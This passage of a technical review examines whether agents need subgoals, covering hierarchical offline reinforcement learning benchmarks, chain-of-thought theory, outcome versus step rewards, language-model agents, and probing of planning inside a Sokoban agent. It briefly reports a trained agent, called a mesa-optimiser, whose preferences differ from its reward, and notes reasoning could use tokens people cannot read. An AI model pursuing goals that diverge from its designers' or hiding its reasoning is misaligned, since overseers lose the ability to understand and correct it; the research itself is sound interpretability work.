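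*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, He and colleagues, 2026) describes CFHRL, an agent that sets subgoals only when it estimates that the final goal is too far away. It then replaces the goal with a state on the way, and repeats this until the target is close enough. In training, it scores each candidate subgoal by the larger of two distances, from the agent to the candidate and from the candidate to the goal. Lower scores are better, so the agent learns to prefer subgoals near the middle. For example, if the goal is 100 steps away, a candidate halfway scores 50 and one ten steps away scores 90.

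Like Czechowski and colleagues, Ke and colleagues argue that states further apart are easier to compare, but they also assume that errors grow with the distance to the goal. Suppose distance estimates are typically off by 10%, and the agent compares a state five steps closer to the goal with one five steps further away. Their formula gives a 24% chance of choosing the wrong state if the goal is 100 steps away, and 47%, close to random guessing, if it is 1,000 steps away. With the goal 100 steps away, an agent comparing a state 50 steps closer with one 50 steps further away would almost never choose the wrong one.

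The table gives success rates in per cent for most of their tasks. For each task, it includes the best of the five flat methods.

| Task | Best flat method | HIQL | CFHRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in giant maze | 68 | 46 | 82 |
| Point in giant maze, data from short trips | 50 | 0 | 57 |
| Ant robot in giant maze | 16 | 65 | 68 |
| Humanoid in giant maze | 3 | 12 | 42 |
| Humanoid in giant maze, data from short trips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
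| One cube | 68 | 15 | 23 |
| Two cubes | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Drawers, windows and other objects | 51 | 38 | 62 |

The biggest improvement over HIQL is in the second row, from 0 to 57%, but QRL, a flat method, gets 50% there. With eight training runs per method and a standard deviation of about eight points, that seven-point difference could be luck. The humanoid result is less likely to be luck, since no flat method gets above 3%. On the cube tasks, subgoals do much worse than a flat method, and Ke and colleagues suggest that precise contact with objects matters more there than waypoints do.

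However, picking the best flat method for each task overstates how well flat methods do, because no single one gets all these scores. GCIQL, the best flat method on the cube tasks, scores zero in every giant maze. QRL scores 68% when moving a point through the maze but 5% when moving one cube. This matters to someone who wants one agent for many tasks, but not to someone who can try several methods on a single task.

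Ke and colleagues also forced their agent to refine the goal a fixed number of times. All the agents in the next table learn their values the same way, so the differences come from how they use subgoals.

| Agent | Point in giant maze | Humanoid in giant maze | Ant playing football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Nearby subgoal, no refinement | 46 | 12 | 13 |
| One refinement | 69 | 9 | 16 |
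| Two refinements | 37 | 2 | 0 |
| Three refinements | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| As many as the agent judges necessary | 82 | 42 | 16 |
| Random states as subgoals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subgoals clearly help here, but only if they are good, and too many are harmful. Ke and colleagues think this is because errors build up with each refinement or because the final target ends up unsuitable for the lower level. When the agent could decide how many refinements to make, it made only about 1.6 on average.

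In the point maze, giving the flat agent a nearby subgoal raised its success rate from 0% to 46%. QRL, which is also flat but learns values differently, reached 68%, so a better way of learning values helped more in this maze than adding a simple subgoal level.

*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Choi, Lee and Seo, 2026) uses a single network to produce a chain of subgoals, starting with the one furthest from the agent, and then an action. In the ant mazes, the agent did poorly without subgoals. Two subgoals were best in the giant maze, while in the large maze, which is smaller, ten were worse than a moderate number. In the task with two cubes and the task with drawers and windows, one subgoal was best and adding more consistently lowered the scores.

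Their agent also does well with cubes, which casts doubt on the conclusion that subgoals are bad for handling objects. With two cubes it succeeds 54% of the time, compared with 23% for GCIQL and 2% for HIQL. Choi and colleagues think HIQL does badly because its lower level receives only the subgoal, which leaves out information about the final goal. Their network receives the final goal at every stage. If they are right, HIQL's poor cube results are evidence against its kind of hierarchy more than against subgoals.

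But the type of network also matters a lot. When Choi and colleagues replaced theirs with a Transformer, the design behind most language models, the success rate fell from 97% to 19% with one cube and from 42% to 2% with three. Both versions used subgoals, so part of the lead over other methods may come from the network.

Hindsight relabelling can make the problem of unreachable subgoals worse. Many agents that learn by acting use it to treat the state where an attempt ended as though it had been the target. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, point out that this helps the lower level but misleads the upper one, which keeps choosing subgoals that don't work. In their method, the upper level gets credit only for subgoals the agent reached, or for points it reached on the way to them. If the agent misses a subgoal, the attempt counts as over, with no further reward.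 The agent then learns to use a few reliable subgoals and makes fewer decisions.

### Why the results differ

Nachum and colleagues found that hierarchy mostly helps with exploration, while Park and colleagues found that it helps when the agent can't explore. Both can be right because the two settings pose different problems. When an agent collects its own data and reward is rare, the hard part is finding the goal, which a flat agent can do if it explores well. The hard part of learning from existing data is combining short pieces of recorded behaviour into a long solution.

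Contrastive reinforcement learning beat the alternatives when Liu and colleagues let it collect its own data, but it failed with eight cubes when Park and colleagues gave it a billion recorded steps. The source of the data might not fully explain the difference, because the robot attempts in Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted 125 steps and involved one object. Someone would have to run the single-goal agent on eight cubes to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the longer task.

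Scores also depend on the kind of recordings an agent learns from. Ke and colleagues used recordings of purposeful movements, while Choi and colleagues used noisier ones. With one cube, GCIQL succeeds 68% of the time in the first group's experiments and 99% in the second's. With two cubes, the order reverses, with success rates of 40% and 23%. Comparing a hierarchical agent's cube score from one paper with a flat agent's score from the other would therefore be a mistake.

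Waypoints suit some tasks better than others. In a maze, almost any point along the route is a useful target, and the agent can pass through it in many ways. Placing a cube depends on small movements near the end, and an intermediate position may leave out important details.

An agent may also need subgoals to learn but not to act. SAW, one of the methods Choi and colleagues compare, uses policies for reaching subgoals to train a flat policy, which then acts without choosing subgoals. It succeeds 73% of the time with the ant in the giant maze, compared with 65% for HIQL and 78% for Choi and colleagues' agent. In the task with drawers and windows, it succeeds 63% of the time, compared with 38% for HIQL. A designer worried about agents choosing their own subgoals might prefer SAW, because the trained agent has no separate level that chooses them.

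### Signs of an unfair comparison

A fair test changes only whether the agent uses subgoals and keeps the data, the network and the way of learning values the same. The following are reasons to doubt a claim that subgoals did or didn't help:

- The agent with subgoals also learns its values differently. If it uses n-step returns, the flat agent should use them too.
- The improvement is only over an older hierarchical agent. The rise from 0 to 57% shrinks to seven points next to the best flat method.
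- The flat agent explores by acting at random. In that case, the experiment compares good exploration with bad exploration.
- The "flat" agent had help with intermediate steps, such as OpenAI Five's rewards for gold or SAW's training with subgoals.
- Only one agent has information that a person supplied. This could be a set of easier goals, a measure of distance, or a map of the states it may choose as subgoals.
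- The researchers adjusted the number of subgoals for each task but left the flat agent on its default settings.
- The headline is an average over tasks that favour one side. CFHRL averages 37.5% over Ke and colleagues' 11 tasks and GCIQL 19.6%, but six of the tasks are giant mazes. On the three object-handling tasks, GCIQL averages 53% and CFHRL 30%.
- The comparison leaves out the cost of finding subgoals. When Ke and colleagues' agent considered 16 candidates at a time in training instead of one, it got through only about half as many updates per second.

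## Check whether a language model has to work through intermediate steps

Language models often write out steps before answering a hard question, which is called chain of thought. Writing these steps can determine whether the model succeeds, even when none of them is a subgoal.

### Intermediate results and subgoals

In the number game Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, for example 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. A model that writes "30 − 25 = 5" has produced an intermediate result, but it may only be trying out sums. If it writes "32 is 4 × 8, so first I need to make 8 from the other three numbers", it has stated a subgoal. When it then calculates that 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, the 8 is both an intermediate result and a completed subgoal.

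The words "first I need" are evidence of a subgoal but not proof, since a model may have picked up the phrase from people's solutions. The earlier test for a subgoal works here too. If someone rules out 30 − 25 + 3, a model aiming for 8 should look for another way to make it. If someone takes away the 4, the model should stop trying to make 8.

### What a transformer can't compute at once

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most language models are transformers, which choose each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel but needs the previous layer's results. A transformer that answers immediately can therefore do many computations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence, however long the question is.

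Some problems seem to need more steps in sequence as they get longer. Suppose five cards lie in a row and each instruction in a list rearranges them. The instruction 2 3 1 5 4 means that the first place gets the card from the second place, the second gets the card from the third, the third gets the card from the first, and the last two cards swap places.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
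| Start | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | D B C A E |
| 1 3 2 4 5 | D C B A E |
| 4 5 3 1 2 | A E B D C |

The task is to decide whether the cards end up in their original order, and here they don't. A model that writes down the order after each instruction only has to apply the next instruction to the last order it wrote, which takes the same amount of work however long the list of instructions is.

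Without writing anything down, a model could combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions and 20 for about a million. The rounds have to happen in sequence, so a model with a fixed number of layers will run out of layers on a long enough list, unless some method needs fewer rounds.

Nobody has proved that a fixed number of layers isn't enough for the cards. The problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems that a circuit can solve in a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, using gates with at most two inputs. TC⁰ is the class of problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, using gates that can take any number of inputs and can also compute majority votes. In both classes, the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input's length. If TC⁰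 and NC¹ are the same class, a fixed number of layers is enough for the cards. Most researchers believe that the classes are different, but this is unproven.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already shown that a fixed-depth transformer that answers at once can only solve problems in TC⁰, if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Using similar limits, Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that, if the conjecture is true, such a transformer can't solve the card problem at every length. A suitable transformer can if it writes one step per instruction.

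Another version of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it requires the stricter assumption that the transformer's numbers have a fixed number of digits. Under this assumption, a transformer without written steps can only solve problems in a smaller class, AC⁰. Circuits in this class provably can't work out whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, while a transformer with written steps can.

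Ordinary mathematics runs into the same limit. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with whole numbers that wrap around at a prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can answer at once for every length of problem unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. But a five-layer transformer of fixed width can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out one operation at a time:

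(7 − 5) × (3 + 4) = 2 × (3 + 4) = 2 × 7 = 14

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input, so later calculations can build on it. By the time a five-layer model has written 100 tokens, a result may have passed through up to 500 layers. Feng and colleagues call this the transformer's effective depth. In their experiments, models that answered immediately mostly got less than 60% right. Models trained on worked solutions learned the tasks reliably and solved problems longer than those in training.

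The extra tokens have to contain intermediate results. Li and colleagues point to a 2022 experiment by Jason Wei and others in which a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than when it answered directly. The argument only requires the model to feed its results back in, so a system could in principle use numbers that people can't interpret instead of readable English.

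A trained model might also do better with written steps simply because its training examples contain more information. To test this, Li and colleagues trained some transformers to predict the partial results without being able to read them back. These models got the same extra information but no extra steps in sequence. On the card problem, only the models that could use their written results did well. The others mostly got about 20% right, the same as guessing among five cards.

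The partial results in the card problem are not subgoals. The model writes B C A E D because the first instruction produces that order. If the instruction were different, the model would write a different order and wouldn't try to reach this one. So this theorem strongly supports the claim that a transformer needs intermediate results for some tasks, but it doesn't support the claim that a transformer needs subgoals.

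### How many written steps are enough

According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), the answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n.

| Written steps | Example for n = 1,000 | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | 10 | At most those that need memory proportional to log n |
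| Proportional to n | 1,000 | The card problem, and anything else that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once |
| Any polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A few intermediate steps add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal don't know of any concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues explain why in their own setting. If each step produces one of two possible tokens, ten steps allow 1,024 different texts, and a parallel computation can check all of them at once. With 1,000 steps there are about 10^301 texts, far too many to check.

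The last row is probably impractical, because it would mean running a large model a million times to answer one question. The proofs that intermediate steps help also use slightly idealised transformers, and they show that suitable network settings exist but not that training will find them.

The negative results are also limited, because they guarantee only that a model of a given depth will fail at some length, which may be longer than the task requires. A deep model may handle 20 rearrangements without writing anything. For a particular task, the first thing to check is whether each step depends on the result of the one before. The steps in adding up a column of figures don't, because the order makes no difference and the model can add many figures at once. If the steps do depend on each other, evaluators should measure accuracy as the task gets longer, with and without written steps.

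### Problems that are easy to compute but hard to learn

Training may not teach a model to compute an answer in one step, even when the model could do so. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studied a puzzle of this kind. The model receives a string of d bits and has to say whether the number of ones in a secret half of the positions is odd or even.

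Anyone who knows the positions can easily compute the answer, but finding them from examples is hard. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million possible sets of 16 positions, and getting closer to the right set doesn't improve the model's answers. A model that has identified 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than a coin toss, since the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Intermediate results break the puzzle into smaller steps. During training, the model is also shown whether the first two secret bits have an odd or even sum, then the next two, and so on. Later results combine these two at a time until one result covers all 16 bits. Each of the 15 results depends on just two earlier numbers. To find them, a learner has to consider at most 1,035 pairs, which is a much smaller problem even when solved 15 times.

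Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, can learn the puzzle with intermediate results in a number of training updates that grows polynomially with d. Without intermediate results, the number grows exponentially. They then trained a standard-sized transformer on the 32-bit puzzle. It learned the task easily with intermediate results but learned nothing in more than two million updates without them.

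The difficulty comes partly from how neural networks learn. The exponential result applies to full gradient descent, which adjusts the network using all the data at once. Wies and colleagues note that a variant with a specially designed starting point can learn the puzzle efficiently. A program that treats each example as a linear equation could also find the secret positions from a few dozen examples. But Wies and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time learning method can learn certain other tasks from final answers alone, if some standard assumptions in cryptography or complexity theory hold. With enough intermediate results, a network can learn any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

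In all of these results, someone who already knows how to solve the task supplies the intermediate answers. For the puzzle, that person has to know the secret positions, so the extra labels reveal a great deal. As with the hierarchical agents, the theory supports giving a learner good intermediate steps but doesn't show that the learner must be able to invent them. Wies and colleagues also leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate results would help as much.

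### Whether each step needs a reward

Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning, without showing it worked solutions. Outcome-only training bases the reward on the final answer, while process supervision rewards each step, so somebody usually has to judge the steps. People may also want to approve steps for safety, but the question here is whether the model can learn without step-by-step rewards.

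In an influential 2023 experiment, Hunter Lightman and others trained a verifier, a second model that assesses proposed solutions to mathematics problems. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), training the verifier on human judgements of each step improved performance by about 8% compared with training it on final answers. This is a useful gain, but the verifier could also learn from final answers alone.

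Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that gaps like this probably come from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the outcomes. Suppose a student takes a 20-question true-or-false test many times, guessing at random and seeing only the total score each time. The student can work out the correct answer to each question by comparing the average total after answering "true" with the average after answering "false".

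Their method does this more generally. It looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible, then passes them to any learning algorithm that needs step rewards. With N recorded attempts of H steps each, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most

constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

where |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover what the policy does. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the data include it. In the test, C is 2, because a student who always gives the right answer does so twice as often as one who guesses. Earlier analyses often required the data to cover whole sequences of answers, which would replace the 2 with 2^20, or about a million.

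The penalty for having only totals is therefore polynomial in the number of steps, but it can still be large. Under this bound, a task ten times as long could need 1,000 times as much data for the same accuracy.

Good coverage is also a demanding condition. In the 20-state combination lock, random attempts almost never reach the last state, so C is about a million and the guarantee is of little use. Step rewards in the theorem's sense wouldn't help either, because the lock gives no reward until it opens. A designer could make the lock easy by rewarding each right action, but that would add information about the combination. The theorem compares a total reward with the step rewards that make it up, so it doesn't rule out that a teacher who knows the solution could help.

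Jia and colleagues assume a fixed set of recorded attempts, but in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that collects its own data. They give a method that learns from outcomes alone in polynomially many attempts, as long as some set of data could cover reasonably well everything the agent might do. Its guarantee is worse than that of a comparable method with step rewards by a factor of roughly H.

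Without that condition, learning from only the total reward can take exponentially more attempts than learning from a reward for each step. Chen and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the agent already knows what each action leads to but has to learn a reward that depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts grows roughly with d² when the agent gets a reward for each step, and exponentially when it gets only the total. Doubling d would roughly quadruple the number of attempts in the first case and square it in the second.

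A total reward can hide information when its parts cancel out. Suppose the reward for the first step rises as the agent gets closer to the right choice, and the reward for the second falls by the same amount. Each reward would guide the agent on its own, but their sum stays flat. These tasks are difficult because there are too many possible choices for any data to cover, and the total doesn't indicate which to try. Their length is not the cause, since they have only two steps.

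For a language model, coverage roughly means that the model already produces the necessary steps some of the time. If it never does, rewarding correct answers can't reinforce those steps.

### Subgoals in Countdown

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with two small language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both did badly at Countdown at first. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

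The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' writing: setting subgoals, working backwards from the target, checking results, and backtracking, or giving up on an approach that isn't working. Before any training on Countdown, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the small Llama but less often than Qwen, and it still rarely backtracked.

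Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the behaviours caused the improvement by first training Llama on example solutions that contained those behaviours, then repeating the reinforcement learning.

| Examples given to Llama first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or filler of the same length | About 30–35% |
| All four behaviours | At least about as good as Qwen |
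| All four behaviours, but every answer wrong | The same as with right answers |

The filler shows that longer answers alone don't help, as with the row of dots. The last row is more surprising because Llama could learn from solutions that failed, so it wasn't just copying correct answers. It needed examples of how to search for a correct answer, and reinforcement learning could then reward the searches that succeeded.

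The experiment doesn't show that the model needed subgoals, because every set of examples that contained useful behaviours included backtracking. Backtracking was also enough on its own for a large improvement. When Llama started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking, while setting subgoals and working backwards became less common. Subgoals persisted when backtracking was the only other behaviour in the examples.

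Countdown may be a poor test of subgoals, because its problems are too short to divide up much and a model can do well by trying different calculations. The counts also include only the subgoals that the model writes down. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and moved on to another attempt. It may still have been checking its results, and a model could likewise keep using subgoals without writing them down.

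Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement by further training Llama on mathematical web pages selected for the four behaviours. A model can therefore learn from ordinary text to set subgoals, without anyone designing a level to choose them.

### Agents that take many actions

An agent that acts in the world can also store intermediate results in its environment. In the Tower of Hanoi, the positions of the discs record everything the agent has achieved so far, so it may not need to write anything down.

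Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, extended this to 20 discs, which require 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate language model call, which received the current position and an overall strategy for the puzzle. The system made every move correctly.

A single model working through the puzzle would have only about an even chance of finishing without a mistake, even if it made just one error in every 1.5 million moves. Dividing up the work lets the system deal with errors one move at a time and means that no call has to read a long history.

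The model didn't have to work out a subgoal in any call. The people who built the system supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves. At least one strategy for this puzzle, moving the smallest disc every other turn, uses no subgoals. The experiment is good evidence that a language model doesn't have to choose subgoals just because a task is long. It doesn't show how the system would do if it had to discover the strategy, and Meyerson and colleagues say they were focusing on execution.

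An agent that isn't given a strategy has to plan, and how often it plans matters. If a plan takes 100 tokens and an action takes five, an agent that plans before each of 200 actions writes 21,000 tokens. If it plans every 20 actions, it writes 2,000. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri and colleagues (2025) ask when planning is worth the computation. Their prompts also show that a plan doesn't have to contain a subgoal. One includes the question "What do you aim to accomplish in the near future", which calls for a subgoal. Another includes a question about what needs doing now to make steady progress, which a model could answer by naming its next action.

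The best recent evidence that subgoals help such agents comes from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating something and putting it away. The 2026 experiment in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* tested whether an agent benefits from past successes themselves or from dividing them into stages. Showing the agent complete records of earlier successes worked worse than showing it none, perhaps because much of each record was irrelevant to what it was doing at the time. Adding an outline of the stages raised the success rate to 92% and cut the average attempt from 21.64 steps to 16.42.

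The benefit was smaller in the full system, which also checks whether actions are possible. Removing the memory that organises the task into stages lowered the success rate by 4.48 percentage points, or six tasks if the test used ALFWorld's usual set of 134. The average attempt became 39% longer, from 14.60 steps to 20.30. As in classical planning, the subgoals seem to have helped more by saving effort than by making new successes possible.

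*HIPIF* (2026) describes an agent built on a three-billion-parameter model that succeeds on 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks. Removing its subgoal structure hurt performance more than removing any other part tested, especially on tasks that involve two objects. But this also removed the system's way of condensing its record of past actions. The agent may have done worse because it had no subgoals, because it had to read a longer and more distracting history, or both. A fair test would remove only the subgoals and keep the condensed history.

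Subgoals can also be good measures of progress without having any effect on the agent. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) had a language model write subgoals for tasks on websites, then measured the share of them that each attempt completed. When a successful attempt was compared with a failed one, the successful one had completed a larger share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. This makes the subgoals useful for spotting attempts that are going wrong. But an agent can complete a step without aiming at it, just as a planner can pass through a landmark, so this figure isn't evidence that the agent needed the subgoals.

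An agent may also write a plan and then ignore it. *Bridging Thought and Action* (2026) compares several versions of a language-model agent that controls a simulated robot. One version had no explicit plan, another stored a list of subgoals but could still choose any tool at each step, and the full system could use tools only as the plan prescribed. Enforcing the plan, rather than just storing it, was critical for reliable success on long navigation tasks with several stages. The largest gains came with openly available models.

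## Test whether an agent has formed subgoals on its own

An agent can form subgoals even if its designer didn't build in a level that chooses them. The designer decides how the parts of a network connect and what earns a reward. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, to increase reward. If storing a target and steering towards it earns more reward, training may produce a network that does this. OpenAI Five may be an example, or it may have learned something that works without subgoals, like the alternating rule for the Tower of Hanoi. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network as well as watch what the agent does.

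### A procedure for finding subgoals

1. Name a candidate subgoal, such as "this box on that square".
2. Train a probe, a simple formula that tries to read the candidate from the network's activity.
3. Change the activity so that the probe gives a different reading, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.
4. Block the usual route to the candidate state, and see whether the agent finds another.

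The last step comes from the behavioural test based on Bratman's two bomber pilots. The middle steps need some explanation.

Let g be the list of numbers describing the activity at one place in the network. For each possible answer k, such as "left" or "right", a linear probe uses a list of weights w_k to compute the score w_k · g. The probe's reading is the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights to recorded examples and test the probe on new ones. They keep the probe simple because a more complicated one might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. For the same reason, they should check that the probe does better than an equally simple one trained only on the network's input.

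Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present. The activity might accompany the behaviour without causing it, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed but moving the needle by hand wouldn't slow the car. To test whether the activity has a causal role, researchers can add w_k to g. This raises the score for k by w_k · w_k, which is always positive, so an agent that uses this information should act as if k were the answer. Researchers should also try adding random numbers of a similar size, because any large disturbance can change what an agent does.

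### Reading plans from a Sokoban agent

The most thorough studies of this kind use Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The agent has to get four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and others introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent for such puzzles. It learns by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game and no level for choosing subgoals. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and the best version updates it three times before each move. The agent rivalled systems with built-in planning, and it solved more puzzles when it could process the opening position several times before moving. Guez and his co-authors concluded that it was planning, but extra time might also help an agent that follows a complicated set of habits without planning.

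Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Each could also predict "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square, so it needed 160 weights. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

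Together, the readings formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they predicted the agent's moves better when it had more time to compute. In some puzzles, the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one or changed which box would go to which target. It also adapted in examples where walls appeared and disappeared during play.

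To test whether the routes caused the behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They then added the numbers for "never" along the short route and the numbers for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route, as a percentage averaged over five probes and 200 puzzles.

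| Layer changed | Agent's route | Same, random numbers | Box's route | Same, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often, so the 56% success rate for the box's route in the first layer is less impressive than it looks. The results for the third layer are hard to explain unless the agent uses the routes.

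### Readable information that has little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a DRC they had trained themselves. They used difficult standard puzzles instead of specially designed ones, and changed the activity more precisely. If h is the activity and p the probe's weights, they replaced h with

h′ = h + max(0, α − p · h) × p / (p · p)

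This is the smallest change that raises the score to at least α.

The next table gives each probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Plain accuracy would be misleading because boxes never leave most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The last two columns show how often changing the activity altered the agent's action as intended. The best case counts a test as a success if any of the alternatives worked, leaving out obvious dead ends.

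| What the probe reads | F1 (%) | Action changed, average (%) | Action changed, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but changing its reading rarely changed what the agent did. Someone who stopped after the second step of the procedure would have concluded that the agent had formed a subgoal.

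The low figure for the agent's direction seems to contradict the success rates of over 90% in the designed puzzles. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain the difference. The agent's direction matters only when it is walking without pushing a box, which is what the designed puzzles tested. The probes had also given weight to activity that was merely correlated with the plan.

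In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used no probes and instead inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which holds one number per square. They found 59 that stored parts of routes, such as "a box will move right from here". Changing the channels for the agent's direction worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the old probe. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to there being more of them.

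### A null result that did not last

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for evidence that the agent compared competing plans. They tried to find a value for each plan in the network's activity and failed. The puzzles on which the agent needed more time were not the ones that took a standard search program longest. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent didn't choose between competing plans.

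The 2025 study found a mechanism by which the network chooses between routes. When two routes lead a box in different directions from the same square, the activity for each direction suppresses the other, and only the stronger remains active. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, cutting the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active. The earlier method missed the mechanism because it tested for a separate number for each plan's value, while the network compares the strength of the routes directly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no subgoals, particularly if nobody has shown that the same method can detect subgoals where they exist.

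The network can also give up a route. If a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it until an alternative becomes stronger. In one puzzle, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity at the wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 puzzles, making such negative activity positive kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for the next few moves. The researchers found similar channels and connections in four other DRC agents that they trained independently.

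### Whether the planned squares are aims

An agent can plan a route without making each step a subgoal. Suppose the network plans to push a box through squares 1, 2 and 3 to a target, and a wall appears on square 2. The network will look for a way around the wall, but it has no reason to bring the box back to square 3, because it was not aiming for any of those squares.

The target is a better candidate for a subgoal, because the network works backwards from it and finds another route to it when one fails. But people supplied that aim, since the puzzle requires a box on every target and the agent earned an extra point in training for each box it put on one. The agent chooses the routes and which box goes to which target. If it switches a box to another target because this makes the puzzle solvable, it is dropping an aim that no longer helps, as one would expect of a subgoal.

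The evidence for even this limited choice is indirect. The most direct measure is the probe for the next target, and changing its reading had almost no effect. But that probe was the least accurate of the four, so the result doesn't settle the question. A better test would use puzzles in which the agent has to leave one box on an ordinary square while it pushes another past. Researchers could probe for that square, change its representation, and block the square to see whether the agent leaves the box somewhere else.

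Sometimes the DRC behaves as if it had conflicting subgoals. In one puzzle, it puts a box on a target, takes that box off to make room for a second box, and repeats this indefinitely. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this with Sussman's block problem, in which achieving one goal undoes another.

At the start of some puzzles, the DRC also walks in a circle without touching a box, although nobody asked it to and it loses 0.1 points for every step. The accuracy of its plan improves about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable times. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six free steps to compute before its first move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

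Thinking time could be a subgoal here, since the agent stops seeking it when it no longer needs it. But training could equally have produced a habit of walking in circles while the plan is unsettled. A probe for whether the agent was walking in a circle had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. So there is good evidence that walking in circles is useful to the agent, but not that the agent represents extra thinking time as a goal.

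Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the DRC a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They also show that its preferences differ slightly from the reward, which favours short solutions. The network favours whichever route connects to the target first, usually the shorter one. When they started the network with two partly finished routes, each two squares short of the target, it chose the 13-square route over the seven-square one. The network chooses between routes, which is much less than inventing an aim that people did not supply.

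### Looking ahead in chess

The DRC is small and plays a puzzle that rewards planning, so it matters whether similar results hold elsewhere. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program whose network can suggest a move without a search program to try out continuations. The paper uses tactical puzzles with a single best line of play, which are hard to solve without considering later moves.

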